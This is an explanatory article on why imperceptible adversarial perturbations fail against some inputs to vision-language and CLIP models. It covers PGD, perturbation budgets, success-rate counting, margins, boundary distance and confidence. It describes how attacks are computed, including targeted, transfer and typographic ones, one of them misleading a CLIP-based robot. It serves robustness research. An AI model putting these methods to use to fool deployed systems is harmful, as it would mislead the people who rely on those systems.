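# Why imperceptible adversarial perturbations fail on some inputs to multimodal models

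## What is an imperceptible attack, and when has it failed?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes and adds to an input to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. The change is imperceptible if a person comparing the original and altered inputs notices no difference. Researchers have studied such changes intensively since 2013, at first on models that sort photographs into categories. Multimodal models, which take in more than one kind of input (usually images and text together), are also vulnerable. In one example from *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a photograph of a tank looks the same after the attack, but Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small open model, describes it as "an ambulance" instead of "a military tank".

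The same attacks also fail on some inputs, and the failures get much less attention than the successes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) is fairly typical. Its appendix reports a success rate below 100%, shows a few failed cases and leaves them to future work.

### One image, one question

A vision-language model accepts an image and text together, such as a photograph of a red bus and the question "What colour is the bus?" Many such models pair an image encoder with a language model that writes the answer. The image encoder is a neural network that cuts the photograph into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. CLIP-L/14, an encoder that many models share, turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. A projection layer then converts these vectors into the format that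 the language model uses for words, so that the patches and the question form one sequence.

The language model uses that sequence to compute a raw score, or logit, for every word it could write next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In the simplest setting, the model writes the word with the highest probability.

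Suppose "red" scores 9, "orange" 6, "brown" 5, and every other word far less. The margin is the score of the model's answer minus the score of the best rival, here 3. The confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer, here about 94%. An attacker who leaves the question unchanged must alter the pixels until another word scores higher than "red". The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer switches from one option to another, including those where "red" and its best rival tie. Each photograph x has a boundary distance, written ρ(x), which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer.

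The other common type of model matches images to captions instead of writing an answer. CLIP, the source of the encoder above, has one encoder for images and another for text. Each produces a vector, and the model compares the two by cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match. To name the colour of the bus, a user supplies "a red bus", "an orange bus" and so on, and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. Margin and boundary are defined as before, with similarities in place of word scores. The attacker tries to turn the image vector away from the correct caption's vector.

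Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, call CLIP an aligned model and contrast it with fused models such as ALBEF, in which a further encoder merges the image and text vectors into a joint one before the model decides. The question-answering model above is closer to the fused kind, since its language model does the merging. In practice the two designs overlap, because many language models use CLIP's image encoder. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PA-Attack*, exploit this overlap by computing the perturbation on the image encoder alone, without using the much larger language model behind it. The perturbation still degrades the captions and answers that the language model produces.

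### The budget and the standard attack

An 8-bit image stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The budget, ε, is the most the attacker may change any one of these values. Papers usually give it in units of 1/255 of the brightness range, which is one level. With a budget of 8/255, for example, a red value of 200 can end up anywhere from 192 to 208. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the attacker may raise or lower each one independently, so the small changes can add up to a large effect on the encoder's output.

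The budget considered small varies between studies. Zhang and colleagues used 2/255. Mei and colleagues describe 2/255 and 4/255 as strict limits and 8/255 as a relaxed one, and Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, uses 8/255 for his stronger attacks. The attack that caused a tank to be identified as an ambulance had a budget of 0.05, or nearly 13/255. All of these limits are rough proxies for invisibility, because a limit on pixel values doesn't account for where in the picture a change is easy to see.

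Sound and text need different limits. Some attackers hide an audio perturbation beneath louder sounds. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can, so Zhang and colleagues limited their text attack to replacing a single token (a word or part of one). This is why work on imperceptible perturbations is mostly about images, even when the model takes several kinds of input.

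The standard way to compute a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} J(f(x_k), y))\big)$$

The attack repeatedly moves every pixel value a little in whichever direction makes the correct answer less likely, then pulls back any value that has gone beyond the budget. Here $x_k$ is the image after k steps, f is the model, y is the correct answer, and J is the loss, which grows as the model does worse on y. The gradient ∇ gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss, α is the step size, and $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ is the projection that pulls values back within the budget. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of two levels, a value that starts at 120 can reach 128 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. The perturbation δ is the difference between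 the last image and the original.

The formula describes an untargeted attack, in which the attacker seeks any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular answer in advance and lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the correct one (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*). The attacker also needs a gradient, which comes from the model under test in a white-box attack and from another model, the surrogate, in a transfer attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker then tries the finished image on the real target, hoping it works there too. Mei and colleagues call their setting gray-box because they have only the target's image encoder.

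*Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (Evtimov, Howes and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this access matters. The paper reports attacks on models that classify memes, images with text on them, as hateful or not hateful. PGD with full access to the model flipped 98% of the memes that the model had classified correctly. A transfer attack, which computed the perturbation on a separate model trained on the same data, flipped 44%. Random noise of the same magnitude flipped only 5 to 8%. The changes were comparable in size, so the difference came from their direction. A meme that survives random noise, or even a transfer attack, may therefore have survived only because the attacker knew too little about the model.

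### What counts as a failure

The attack success rate is the share of attacked samples on which the attack meets its stated goal. That leaves open which samples belong in the count. Evtimov and colleagues had to settle this, because their models classified only 60 to 70% of the memes correctly with no attack at all. They counted only the memes that the model had right to begin with:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{samples right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{samples right before the attack}}$$

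If a model answers 80 of 100 samples correctly and an attack makes it answer 60 of those 80 incorrectly, the attack's success rate is 60/80, or 75%. Dividing by all 100 samples gives 60%, which is too low because the model had already answered 20 of them incorrectly. Counting every wrong answer after the attack gives 80% if those 20 stay wrong, which is too high because it counts the model's original mistakes as successes. The samples that the model got wrong before the attack are neither successes nor failures, so the only failures to explain are the 20 that it still answers correctly afterward.

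Comparing accuracy before and after an attack can badly understate how many right answers the attack turned wrong, because wrong answers that become right offset them. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) applied ordinary changes to images, with no attacker involved, and tracked each answer separately. Shifting the picture turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, a net loss of only 76. Adversarial perturbations are designed to make answers wrong, so the gap between the net loss and the number of right answers lost should usually be smaller for them, but there is no reason to expect it to disappear. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) nevertheless follows earlier work in reporting the drop in accuracy as the success rate for untargeted attacks on visual grounding, the task of locating the object that a phrase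 describes.

Whether an attack counts as a failure also depends on its goal. If the attacker wants "an ambulance" and the model wrongly writes "a truck", a targeted attack has failed but an untargeted one has succeeded. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested a captioning model and counted an attack as successful only if the new caption matched the target caption exactly, which is about the strictest rule possible. The attack succeeded on 95.8% of images. The remaining 4.2% count as failures, but the model may still have described those images incorrectly.

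*DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark that covers text and images, starts with samples that the model initially answered correctly and counts a sample as broken if at least one of its attack methods works. A failure therefore means that every method failed, which is much better evidence of resistance than one unsuccessful run. For its text attacks, the benchmark also reruns each unchanged request eight times to measure how often the answer changes without an attack.

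There is no common standard for what counts as an imperceptible attack or a failed one. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the protocols for evaluating multimodal robustness as fragmented. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how successes were counted, and rates from different papers may not measure the same thing.

### Four explanations for the failures

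Failures are common enough to need explaining. Mei and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, at 8/255. Its captioning score on COCO, a standard set of photographs, fell from 115.5 to 3.6. Its score on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, fell from 74.5 to 31.9, so it still answered many questions correctly. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, since a yes-or-no question is easy to get right by chance. Four explanations have been proposed for such failures. They appear mostly as remarks beside failed examples in attack papers, and few of those papers test them.

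The simplest explanation for a failed attack is that the perturbation was too small to cross the decision boundary. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) gives the clearest statement of this explanation, though for a visible attack, in which an attacker uses a sticker with text on it to mislead a household robot that identifies objects with CLIP. In all 19 failed episodes, the sticker's similarity score never rose above the threshold of 0.28, and the robot behaved exactly as it had without the sticker. This explanation nearly restates the failure, since an attack that leaves the answer unchanged has by definition not crossed the boundary. It becomes informative only when someone estimates the boundary distance ρ(x) and compares it with the perturbation budget.

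The second possible explanation is that the model was nearly certain of "red", which gave the attacker a larger margin to overcome. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis. *AirflowAttack* (2026), which attacks models that interpret infrared images taken from above, reports the model's confidence before and after the attack for several images whose label did not change. It attributes their resistance instead to strong geometric features in the scene and to its single perturbation, which cannot adapt to each image.

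A third proposed explanation is that faint noise cannot overcome a strong match between image and text, such as a large red bus and the words "a red bus". Colour is the usual example. Mei and colleagues come closest to this explanation when they discuss a failed attack on a question about the colour of a zebra. However, they suggest that the language model already associates zebras with black and white and may answer from that association, whatever the image encoder sends it. This would not require the image and the text to match. *PDA* (2026), a paper on defences, also lists clothing colour among the simple attributes that attacked models got wrong, so colour is not safe from attack in general.

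Ambiguity is the last of the four. If an image or a question allows several acceptable answers, an attack can change the output without producing an error. *QAIR* (2021) shows this for image search, a task with no text. The attack replaced the top results, but the new ones were still relevant to the picture. Ambiguity could also help an attack, since the margin between two nearly equal answers is small, and a small margin ought to make the answer easier to flip.

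High confidence and a strong match are both proposed reasons why the boundary might lie far from a given image, so either could be true together with the first explanation. The ambiguity explanation differs because the attack may well have crossed a boundary, but the result did not count as an error under the counting rule.

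## When is a perturbation too small to cross the decision boundary?

An attack with budget ε can change the answer on an image x only if ε is at least the boundary distance ρ(x). If ρ(x) is 3/255, every perturbation within 2/255 fails, however well the attacker computes it. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, define the distance in essentially this way:

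$$\rho(x) = \min\{\|\delta\|_\infty : \text{the answer on } x+\delta \text{ differs from the answer on } x\}$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, which is the quantity that the budget limits. The formula for the margin is:

$$m(x) = z_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} z_j(x)$$

The original answer has score $z_c$, and its rivals have scores $z_j$. The margin is $z_c - \max_{j \neq c} z_j$, which is zero at the decision boundary.

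Computing the margin takes one run of the model, but the boundary distance is far harder to find. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that even deciding whether some perturbation within a given budget changes the answer is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method can do it exactly in reasonable time for every large network. Most of the theory therefore tries to infer the boundary distance from the margin.

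### The linear case

The link is exact when the margin is a linear function of the pixel values, so that each value has a fixed effect on it. Take a model with only two possible answers, and scale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which makes one brightness level 1/255. Let g be the gradient of the margin, a list of the effect of each pixel value. A perturbation then changes the margin as follows:

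$$m(x+\delta) = m(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as negative as possible, and each $\delta_i$ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The best choice is to lower every pixel value that has a positive $g_i$ by the full ε, and to raise every value that has a negative $g_i$ by the same amount. Each value then takes $\varepsilon|g_i|$ off the margin. The answer switches when the total loss equals the margin, which gives the smallest sufficient budget:

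$$\rho(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proves a general version of this result and shows that it is exact for linear classifiers. If the budget limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the largest single change, the denominator would be the Euclidean length of the gradient.

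Consider two made-up samples:

| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5 | 8 |
| Confidence, with two possible answers | 99.3% | 99.97% |
| Sum of absolute gradient entries | 400 | 1,200 |
| Smallest sufficient budget | 3.2/255 | 1.7/255 |
| Margin after the best attack at 2/255 | 1.9 | −1.4 |

A perturbation of 2/255 changes the model's answer on B but not on A, even though the model is more confident about B. B starts with a larger margin, but that margin shrinks three times as fast as A's. The formula does not imply that confidence and resistance go together, so whether they tend to in real models has to be measured.

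Two properties of images increase the distance a little. Pixel values are whole brightness levels, so the attacker would need a change of two levels for B and four for A. Also, a pixel value already at 0 or 255 can move in only one direction, which may be the wrong one. Hein and Andriushchenko refine their result to account for this limit.

The formula also shows why random noise is a poor attack. Suppose sample A is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and all of its 150,528 pixel values affect the margin equally. Changing one value by 2/255 moves the margin by about 0.00002. If the attacker gets every sign right, these effects add up to 3.1. If the signs are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.008, smaller by a factor of 388 (the square root of 150,528). This fits the meme experiments of Evtimov and colleagues, in which random noise flipped the classification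 of far fewer memes than PGD did.

With more than two possible answers, each rival has its own boundary, and the nearest one may not belong to the runner-up. In the earlier example of the bus, "red" leads "orange" by 3 and "brown" by 4. Suppose the gradient sum is 300 for the gap to "orange" and 800 for the gap to "brown". Dividing each gap by its gradient sum gives a distance of about 2.6/255 to "orange" and 1.3/255 to "brown", so "brown" has the closer boundary despite its lower score. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of ratio, with Euclidean distances, to identify the nearest boundary. A targeted attack that aims for "orange" needs at least 2.6/255, about twice the perturbation needed to produce some wrong answer.

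### A guarantee when the boundary is curved

Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient changes as the attacker alters the image. Sample A's gradient sum might shrink, or it might rise from 400 to 800, in which case a budget well below 3.2/255 could be enough. Ruling out every attack of a given size requires an upper bound on how steep the margin can become.

Suppose the margin never changes by more than L per unit of budget. Then a perturbation δ leaves a margin of at least $m(x) - L\|\delta\|_\infty$, which is positive whenever δ is smaller than m(x)/L. This gives a lower bound on the boundary distance:

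$$\rho(x) \geq \frac{m(x)}{L}$$

L is a Lipschitz constant, but versions of the bound differ in what it measures. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) gives each rival answer its own constant and takes the smallest resulting ratio. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, work with the per-pixel budget and add the constant of the correct answer's score to that of the steepest score. The resulting bound is valid but conservative, because it allows for one score falling as fast as possible while the other rises as fast as possible.

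Kanai and colleagues call a sample "potentially misclassified" if its margin is too small to guarantee that every perturbation within the budget fails. The word "potentially" is needed because perturbations larger than m/L may succeed or fail, while all smaller ones must fail.

The guarantee can even rank samples in the wrong order. If A and B belong to the same model, an L that holds for both must be at least 1,200. Dividing their margins by 1,200 guarantees B's robustness up to 1.7/255 and A's only up to 1.1/255, although A actually withstands perturbations up to 3.2/255. Ngnawé and colleagues note more generally that even when a model has a Lipschitz constant, the image closer to the boundary can have the larger margin. Brau and colleagues write that a large margin doesn't indicate robustness unless L is known and small.

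### Why the guarantee is loose for large networks

A quick way to find an L for a whole network is to multiply the constants of its layers, since each layer can stretch a change by at most its own constant. If each of 24 layers can at most double a change, the product is about 17 million. With an L of that size, sample A's guarantee would cover less than a ten-thousandth of one brightness level. A perturbation would be stretched that much only if it lined up with the most sensitive direction of every layer in turn, and usually none does. Brau and colleagues therefore call the product overly pessimistic.

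Transformers, the networks behind most current vision-language models, have attention layers that multiply the input by weights computed from that same input, so no single constant limits their sensitivity over all possible inputs. Researchers can replace or constrain these layers, but so far this has considerably reduced accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes text models with 145 million parameters. One with L below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Another matched the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary baseline, but only with an upper bound on L of $10^{264}$. That model's true sensitivity may be vastly lower, but dividing any realistic margin by this bound gives a guarantee of practically zero.

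A single L also has to cover every image. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that an ideal classifier would be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. Those transitions would determine L even for images far from them. They therefore bound the steepness only in a neighbourhood of x. If the gradient sum stays at or below 500 everywhere within 3/255 of sample A, no perturbation smaller than 5/500, or about 2.6/255, can change its classification. A larger neighbourhood can weaken the guarantee. If the sum reached 2,000 somewhere within 10/255, a bound over that neighbourhood would guarantee only 0.6/255.

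In their experiments, the local limits on L were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. But they tested only kernel methods (an older family of classifiers) and networks with one hidden layer. They note that the computation grows rapidly with the number of layers, which rules it out for a model like CLIP.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to guarantee that CLIP's vector for an attacked image keeps a cosine similarity above 0.5 with its vector for the original. The method averages the encoder's output over many noisy copies of the image and adds trained components that reduce the effect of the noise. The guarantee holds only up to a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length. For comparison, changing every value of a 224-by-224 photograph by one level gives a length of about 1.5.

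With the stronger noise setting, the guarantee covered only 0.8% of images at a length of 0.75. Yet at a length of 2, the stronger of the two attacks left 98% of images above the 0.5 threshold, though nearly all of them lacked a guarantee at that length. A better attack could flip some of these images, but a missing guarantee is still weak evidence that an image is easy to flip.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues estimate ρ(x) by running an attack with no limit on perturbation size, which searches for the nearest image that gets a different answer, and measuring the change it makes. This estimate can be too high but not too low, because the attack may have missed a closer image. The true distance therefore lies between the largest perturbation size proven not to change the answer and the smallest one found to change it.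 For a large vision-language model, that range can be very wide.

### The red car and the blue car

Models that match images to captions allow a more exact calculation, at least for the last step. CLIP-style models score each caption by multiplying its cosine similarity with the image by a fixed number, as *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) explains. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with "a red car" and 0.25 with "a blue car", CLIP's multiplier of 100 gives scores of 30 and 25, so the margin is 5. If these are the only two captions, the confidence in "a red car" is 99.3%.

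How far must the image vector move before the answer switches? Write z for the image vector and $u_r$ and $u_b$ for the two caption vectors, all of length 1. The gap between the similarities is the dot product of z with $u_r - u_b$. Moving z by some distance can therefore shrink the gap by at most that distance times the length of $u_r - u_b$, a rule that Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, state for any pair of captions. If the two captions have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with each other, the calculation is short:

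$$\|u_r - u_b\| = \sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.447, \qquad \frac{0.05}{0.447} \approx 0.11$$

So the image vector must move by about 0.11, a turn of about 6.4 degrees, to reach the boundary. Xia and colleagues derive an exact formula for vectors that keep their length of 1, and it gives the same result, with a cosine similarity of 0.994 between the old and new vectors at the boundary.

The 0.9 figure is an assumption, but a reasonable one. *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between captions in four benchmarks using Long-CLIP-L, a version of CLIP for longer texts. The average pair scored 0.84 to 0.88, and each caption's closest neighbour averaged 0.92 to 0.94. Those captions were long and detailed, so short phrases that differ in one colour word may behave differently.

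The size of the move needed depends on how similar the captions are. If their similarity were 0.5 instead of 0.9, a move of 0.05 would be enough to close the same gap. The scores of similar captions rise and fall together as the image vector moves, so closing a given gap takes a larger move. However, similar captions also tend to start with a smaller gap, which helps the attacker. A simpler rule in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) does not account for the effect of similarity and guarantees an unchanged answer only for moves up to half the gap, here 0.025. That would be the exact limit only if the two caption vectors pointed in opposite directions.

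The multiplier doesn't affect the distance to the decision boundary. With a multiplier of 10, the margin would be 0.5 and the confidence 62%, but the two similarities would still be equal at the same point. The 99.3% confidence therefore depends on how CLIP scales its scores as well as on the photograph.

The calculation leaves out the encoder, which determines how far a given pixel change moves the image vector. If the attacker can move the vector towards the boundary by 0.08 for each brightness level of budget, the attack succeeds at about 1.4/255. If each level yields only 0.03, it needs about 3.7/255, so an attack at 2/255 fails. The results of Xia and colleagues suggest that the 0.11 to the boundary is a short distance. At a perturbation length of 8, or about five levels in every pixel value, their stronger attack pushed roughly 95% of images below a cosine of 0.5, a move of at least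 1, even with their defence in place. However, their attack only had to push the vector away from its starting point, while an attacker who wants "a blue car" has to push it in a particular direction.

### Boundaries in classification, retrieval and free text

In classification, the list of possible answers is fixed, and a perturbation causes an error if it crosses the boundary with any other answer. When the classifier is CLIP, the boundaries depend on the captions it is given. Yang and colleagues describe the captions as dividing the space of image vectors into cells, one for each caption. Adding "a maroon car" to the list creates a new cell, possibly right next to the photograph of the red car. If the model still answers "a red car" on the original photograph, the addition either shortens the photograph's distance to the nearest boundary or leaves it unchanged. The distance therefore depends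 on both the photograph and the list of captions, so the same perturbation can fail with one list and succeed with another.

In retrieval, a model searches a collection for the best match, and researchers commonly count the search as correct if a right caption appears among the top 5 or top 10 results. Zheng and colleagues point out that crossing the nearest boundary is then not enough, because the right caption only drops to second place. Under a top-10 rule, the attacker must rank ten wrong captions above the right one at once. If the image has several right captions, all of them must leave the top 10. The distance to the boundary is therefore at least as large under a top-10 rule as under a top-1 rule, and usually larger.

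The rule also changes which images an attack can count as successes. Zheng and colleagues report that, before any attack, CLIP ViT-B/32 ranks a correct caption first for 50% of COCO images and in the top 10 for 84%. About a third of the images are therefore already errors if a correct caption must rank first, but can still be attacked if it only has to be in the top 10.

When someone searches for an image with a text query, the query rather than an image is the point, and the images in the collection form the boundaries around it. An attacker who alters those images moves the boundaries but not the query.

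The decision boundary is least clear-cut when the model answers in free text. For a one-word answer, the model acts as a classifier whose options are all the words in its vocabulary. A longer answer involves one such choice per word, each with its own margin. If the model always picks the highest-scoring word, the exact wording stays the same only while every margin is positive, so the distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes any word. That word may well be unimportant. A very small perturbation could turn "The bus is red" into "This bus is red", while making the model name another colour would take a much larger one.

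Whether a perturbation is too small depends on the input's distance to a wrong answer, and measuring that distance requires a rule for which sentences count as wrong. Xia and colleagues note that existing guarantees for models that write text rely on sorting outputs into classes, such as harmful and harmless. The decision boundary then runs between the classes, so a change in wording that keeps the output in the same class doesn't count as a change.

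## Are confident predictions harder to attack?

High confidence doesn't guarantee a large margin, and a large margin doesn't guarantee that an image is far from the decision boundary. Researchers who attribute a failed attack to a confident prediction assume both, and conclude that the boundary was too far away for a perturbation within the budget to reach. Confidence would be a convenient substitute for boundary distance because it comes with every answer, whereas estimating the distance takes an attack or a long calculation.

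### From confidence to margin

When a model chooses between two options, the softmax function depends only on the margin m:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

A margin of 2 gives a confidence of 88%. Multiplying all the model's scores by 5 raises the margin to 10 and the confidence to over 99.99%. But as with CLIP's multiplier, the boundary doesn't move, so an attacker needs exactly the same perturbation as before. In the formula for the linear case, the margin and the gradient sum both grow fivefold, so their ratio stays the same.

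Developers sometimes rescale a finished model's scores in this way so that its confidence better matches how often it is right. If one model is 88% confident about a photograph and another is 99.99% confident, we can't tell from this which is easier to attack.

A weaker claim could still be true, namely that within a single model the more confident of two predictions lies farther from the boundary. Rescaling can't upset this ranking when there are only two options. With more options it can:

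| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals close to the answer | 1, behind by 2 | 100, each behind by 4 |
| Margin | 2 | 4 |
| Confidence | 88% | 35% |
| Confidence with all scores multiplied by 5 | 99.995% | 99.99998% |

Photograph 2 has twice the margin of Photograph 1 but much lower confidence, because a hundred low-scoring categories together hold most of the probability. After the rescaling, Photograph 2 has the higher confidence. The example is made up, but something similar can happen in a classifier with many dog breeds among its categories. Rescaling doesn't change which photograph has the larger margin, so the margin is the better quantity to test.

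Confidence also barely differs between images once it is close to 100%, even if their margins are very different. In 32-bit arithmetic, margins of 20 and 40 both give a confidence that rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient of a loss computed from that value can vanish.

The probability of a written answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. An answer with ten words at 95% each has an overall probability of about 60%, and so does one with nine words at nearly 100% and one at 60%. An attacker who wants to change any word at all would probably find the second answer easier, since one of its words has a fairly likely alternative.

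### From margin to distance

Ngnawé and colleagues studied the link between margin and distance in 2024. They call a model margin-consistent if sorting images by margin puts them in the same order as sorting them by boundary distance:

$$\rho(x_1) \leq \rho(x_2) \iff m(x_1) \leq m(x_2)$$

They prove that the margin works as a warning sign exactly when the model is margin-consistent. If it is, every budget has a cutoff that separates the images an attacker can flip from those no attacker can. If even one pair of images breaks the rule, as samples A and B did, some budget has no such cutoff. At 2/255, for example, any cutoff high enough to flag B also flags A, even though A resists attack at that budget.

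No real network meets the condition perfectly, so they used the Kendall rank correlation to measure how closely it holds. This is the share of image pairs that margin and distance rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.8 means that the two agree on 90% of pairs, and zero means that they agree on half, as they would by chance.

The main experiment covered 32 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories. All had gone through adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training so that it learns to withstand perturbations. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the boundary distance of 10,000 test images for each classifier and checked how well the margin predicted which images an attacker could flip within 8/255. They also tested five ImageNet classifiers on 1,000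 larger photographs, with a budget of 4/255. Two CIFAR-10 models stood out, one from Ding and colleagues (2020) and one from Xu and colleagues (2023). The last column below gives the share of resistant images wrongly flagged when the margin cutoff is high enough to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

| Classifiers | Kendall correlation | Resistant images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of the 19 for CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13 to 33% |
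| Ding and colleagues' model | 0.28 | 83% |
| Xu and colleagues' model | 0.43 | 83% |
| 13 for CIFAR-100 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12 to 30% |
| 5 for ImageNet | 0.63 to 0.78 | 25 to 36% |

For most of these models, the margin is a good but far from perfect guide. For the two exceptions, it is nearly useless as a filter. Both were trained with methods that try to enlarge the boundary distance directly, but that can't fully explain the result, because a model that Ding and colleagues trained to resist perturbations of limited Euclidean length reached a correlation of 0.66. Overall robustness doesn't explain it either. The model from Xu and colleagues kept 64% accuracy under attack, among the highest in the group, and across the other models the strength of the correlation did not depend on this accuracy.

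Ngnawé and colleagues hypothesize that margin tracks distance in a margin-consistent model because the layers before the last one stretch distances by about the same factor for every image, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. The gradient sum is then similar from image to image, so the margin alone determines which image is closer to the boundary. Their measurements fit this hypothesis. The distance in pixels between an image and its nearest altered version correlated with the distance between the two images' internal vectors, and that distance correlated with the margin.

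Correcting for the last layer by dividing each margin by the distance between the two answers' weight vectors, as with the captions of the red and the blue car, changed the correlations by at most 0.04. Training a small additional network to predict boundary distance using the internal vectors raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.57 for one of the two exceptions and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. The internal vectors therefore contained information about boundary distance that the margin did not reflect.

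These results are about raw margins in image classifiers built to resist attack. In an ordinary classifier, an attacker can often change the prediction for every test image within the usual perturbation budgets. Ngnawé and colleagues note that all the images then lie close to the decision boundary, so differences in their distance from it may mean little. Vision-language models mostly lack adversarial training, so a correlation of 0.8 in a CIFAR classifier is no particular reason to expect a correlation in CLIP or LLaVA.

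### Does confidence go with fewer successful attacks?

A more direct approach is to attack many samples and see whether those with confident predictions survive more often. Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, did this with object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and give it a label and a confidence. Unusually, their attacks altered one object to disrupt another that did not overlap it. Perturbing a sandwich, for example, made one detector miss a bottle. For each combination of five detectors and three attacks, they took 4,000 images from COCO and randomly chose which object to alter and which to target.

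A vanishing attack tries to make the target disappear from the detector's output, a mislabelling attack tries to give it a particular wrong label, and an untargeted attack tries to disrupt the detections in general. Lower confidence in the target went with higher success for all 15 combinations. The table gives the logistic regression coefficients for confidence:

| Detector | Vanishing | Mislabelling | Untargeted |
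|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | −0.77 | −2.23 | −3.91 |
| SSD | −1.06 | −1.62 | −2.33 |
| RetinaNet | −3.06 | −6.13 | −6.05 |
| Faster R-CNN | −2.08 | −3.90 | −3.72 |
| Cascade R-CNN | −1.30 | −2.43 | −3.18 |

A logistic regression relates the detector's confidence to the odds of a successful attack, which are the number of successes per failure. If the coefficient is b, raising the confidence by c multiplies the odds by $e^{bc}$. With b at −3.91, raising the confidence from 0 to 1 would cut the odds to about a fiftieth. But Li and Shafto attacked only objects that the detector had found with a confidence of at least 0.3, so their targets don't span that whole range.

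A rise in confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 is more realistic. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of targets (odds of 0.25) at a confidence of 0.5. At 0.9, the success rate falls to about 5% with the coefficient of −3.91 and to about 15.5% with the coefficient of −0.77. Higher confidence lowers the success rate in both cases, but in the second it is a weak predictor of whether a particular attack will work.

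This is limited evidence about imperceptible attacks, because the regressions used runs with no limit on the perturbation, so a pixel could go from black to white. Li and Shafto also ran the attacks with a limit of 0.05, or nearly 13/255, and report slightly lower success and the same trends, but they did no hypothesis tests on those runs. Confidence was also the only predictor in the regressions. Targets that the model predicts with high confidence may differ from the others in other ways, such as their size or how much of them is hidden, and any of these could be the cause.

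Third, part of the link follows from the definition of success. An object counts as found only if the detector's confidence in it is at least 0.3, so a target that starts at 0.35 is already close to counting as missed. This effect should be strongest for vanishing attacks. Yet their coefficients are the weakest of the three attack types for every detector, so the threshold probably isn't the whole explanation.

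Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, found the same direction for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Their attack prints a word in yellow at eight places on a photograph. It is plainly visible, and it works because the model reads the word. They tried 579 words on 30,940 ImageNet photographs that the model had classified correctly, and grouped the photographs by the probability that the model had originally given to the right label. The attack succeeded less often as this probability rose, for strong, moderate and weak words alike. They show the decline as curves, without a coefficient or a table of rates. (One sentence in the paper calls the high-probability images difficult to classify, but by its own definition they are the easy ones.)

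Their next experiment gives some idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing the probability. Each of 579 photographs had to get a different word. Giving the strongest words to the photographs with the highest probabilities worked about as well as assigning words at random, while giving those photographs the weakest words worked worse. Choosing words by their similarity to the photograph improved success by 21% over random choice, and starting with the high-probability photographs added no measurable improvement. The trend appears across thousands of images, but an attacker could hardly use it.

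### Can something else predict resistance better?

If confidence measured distance to the decision boundary well, it would be hard to find a better predictor of which samples can be attacked. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) compares confidence with a small neural network trained to predict this. For a given model, a sample is attackable if its boundary distance ρ(x) is below a small threshold and robust if it is above a much larger one. Samples in between are neither. A sample is universally attackable or universally robust if it meets the corresponding definition for every model in a set.

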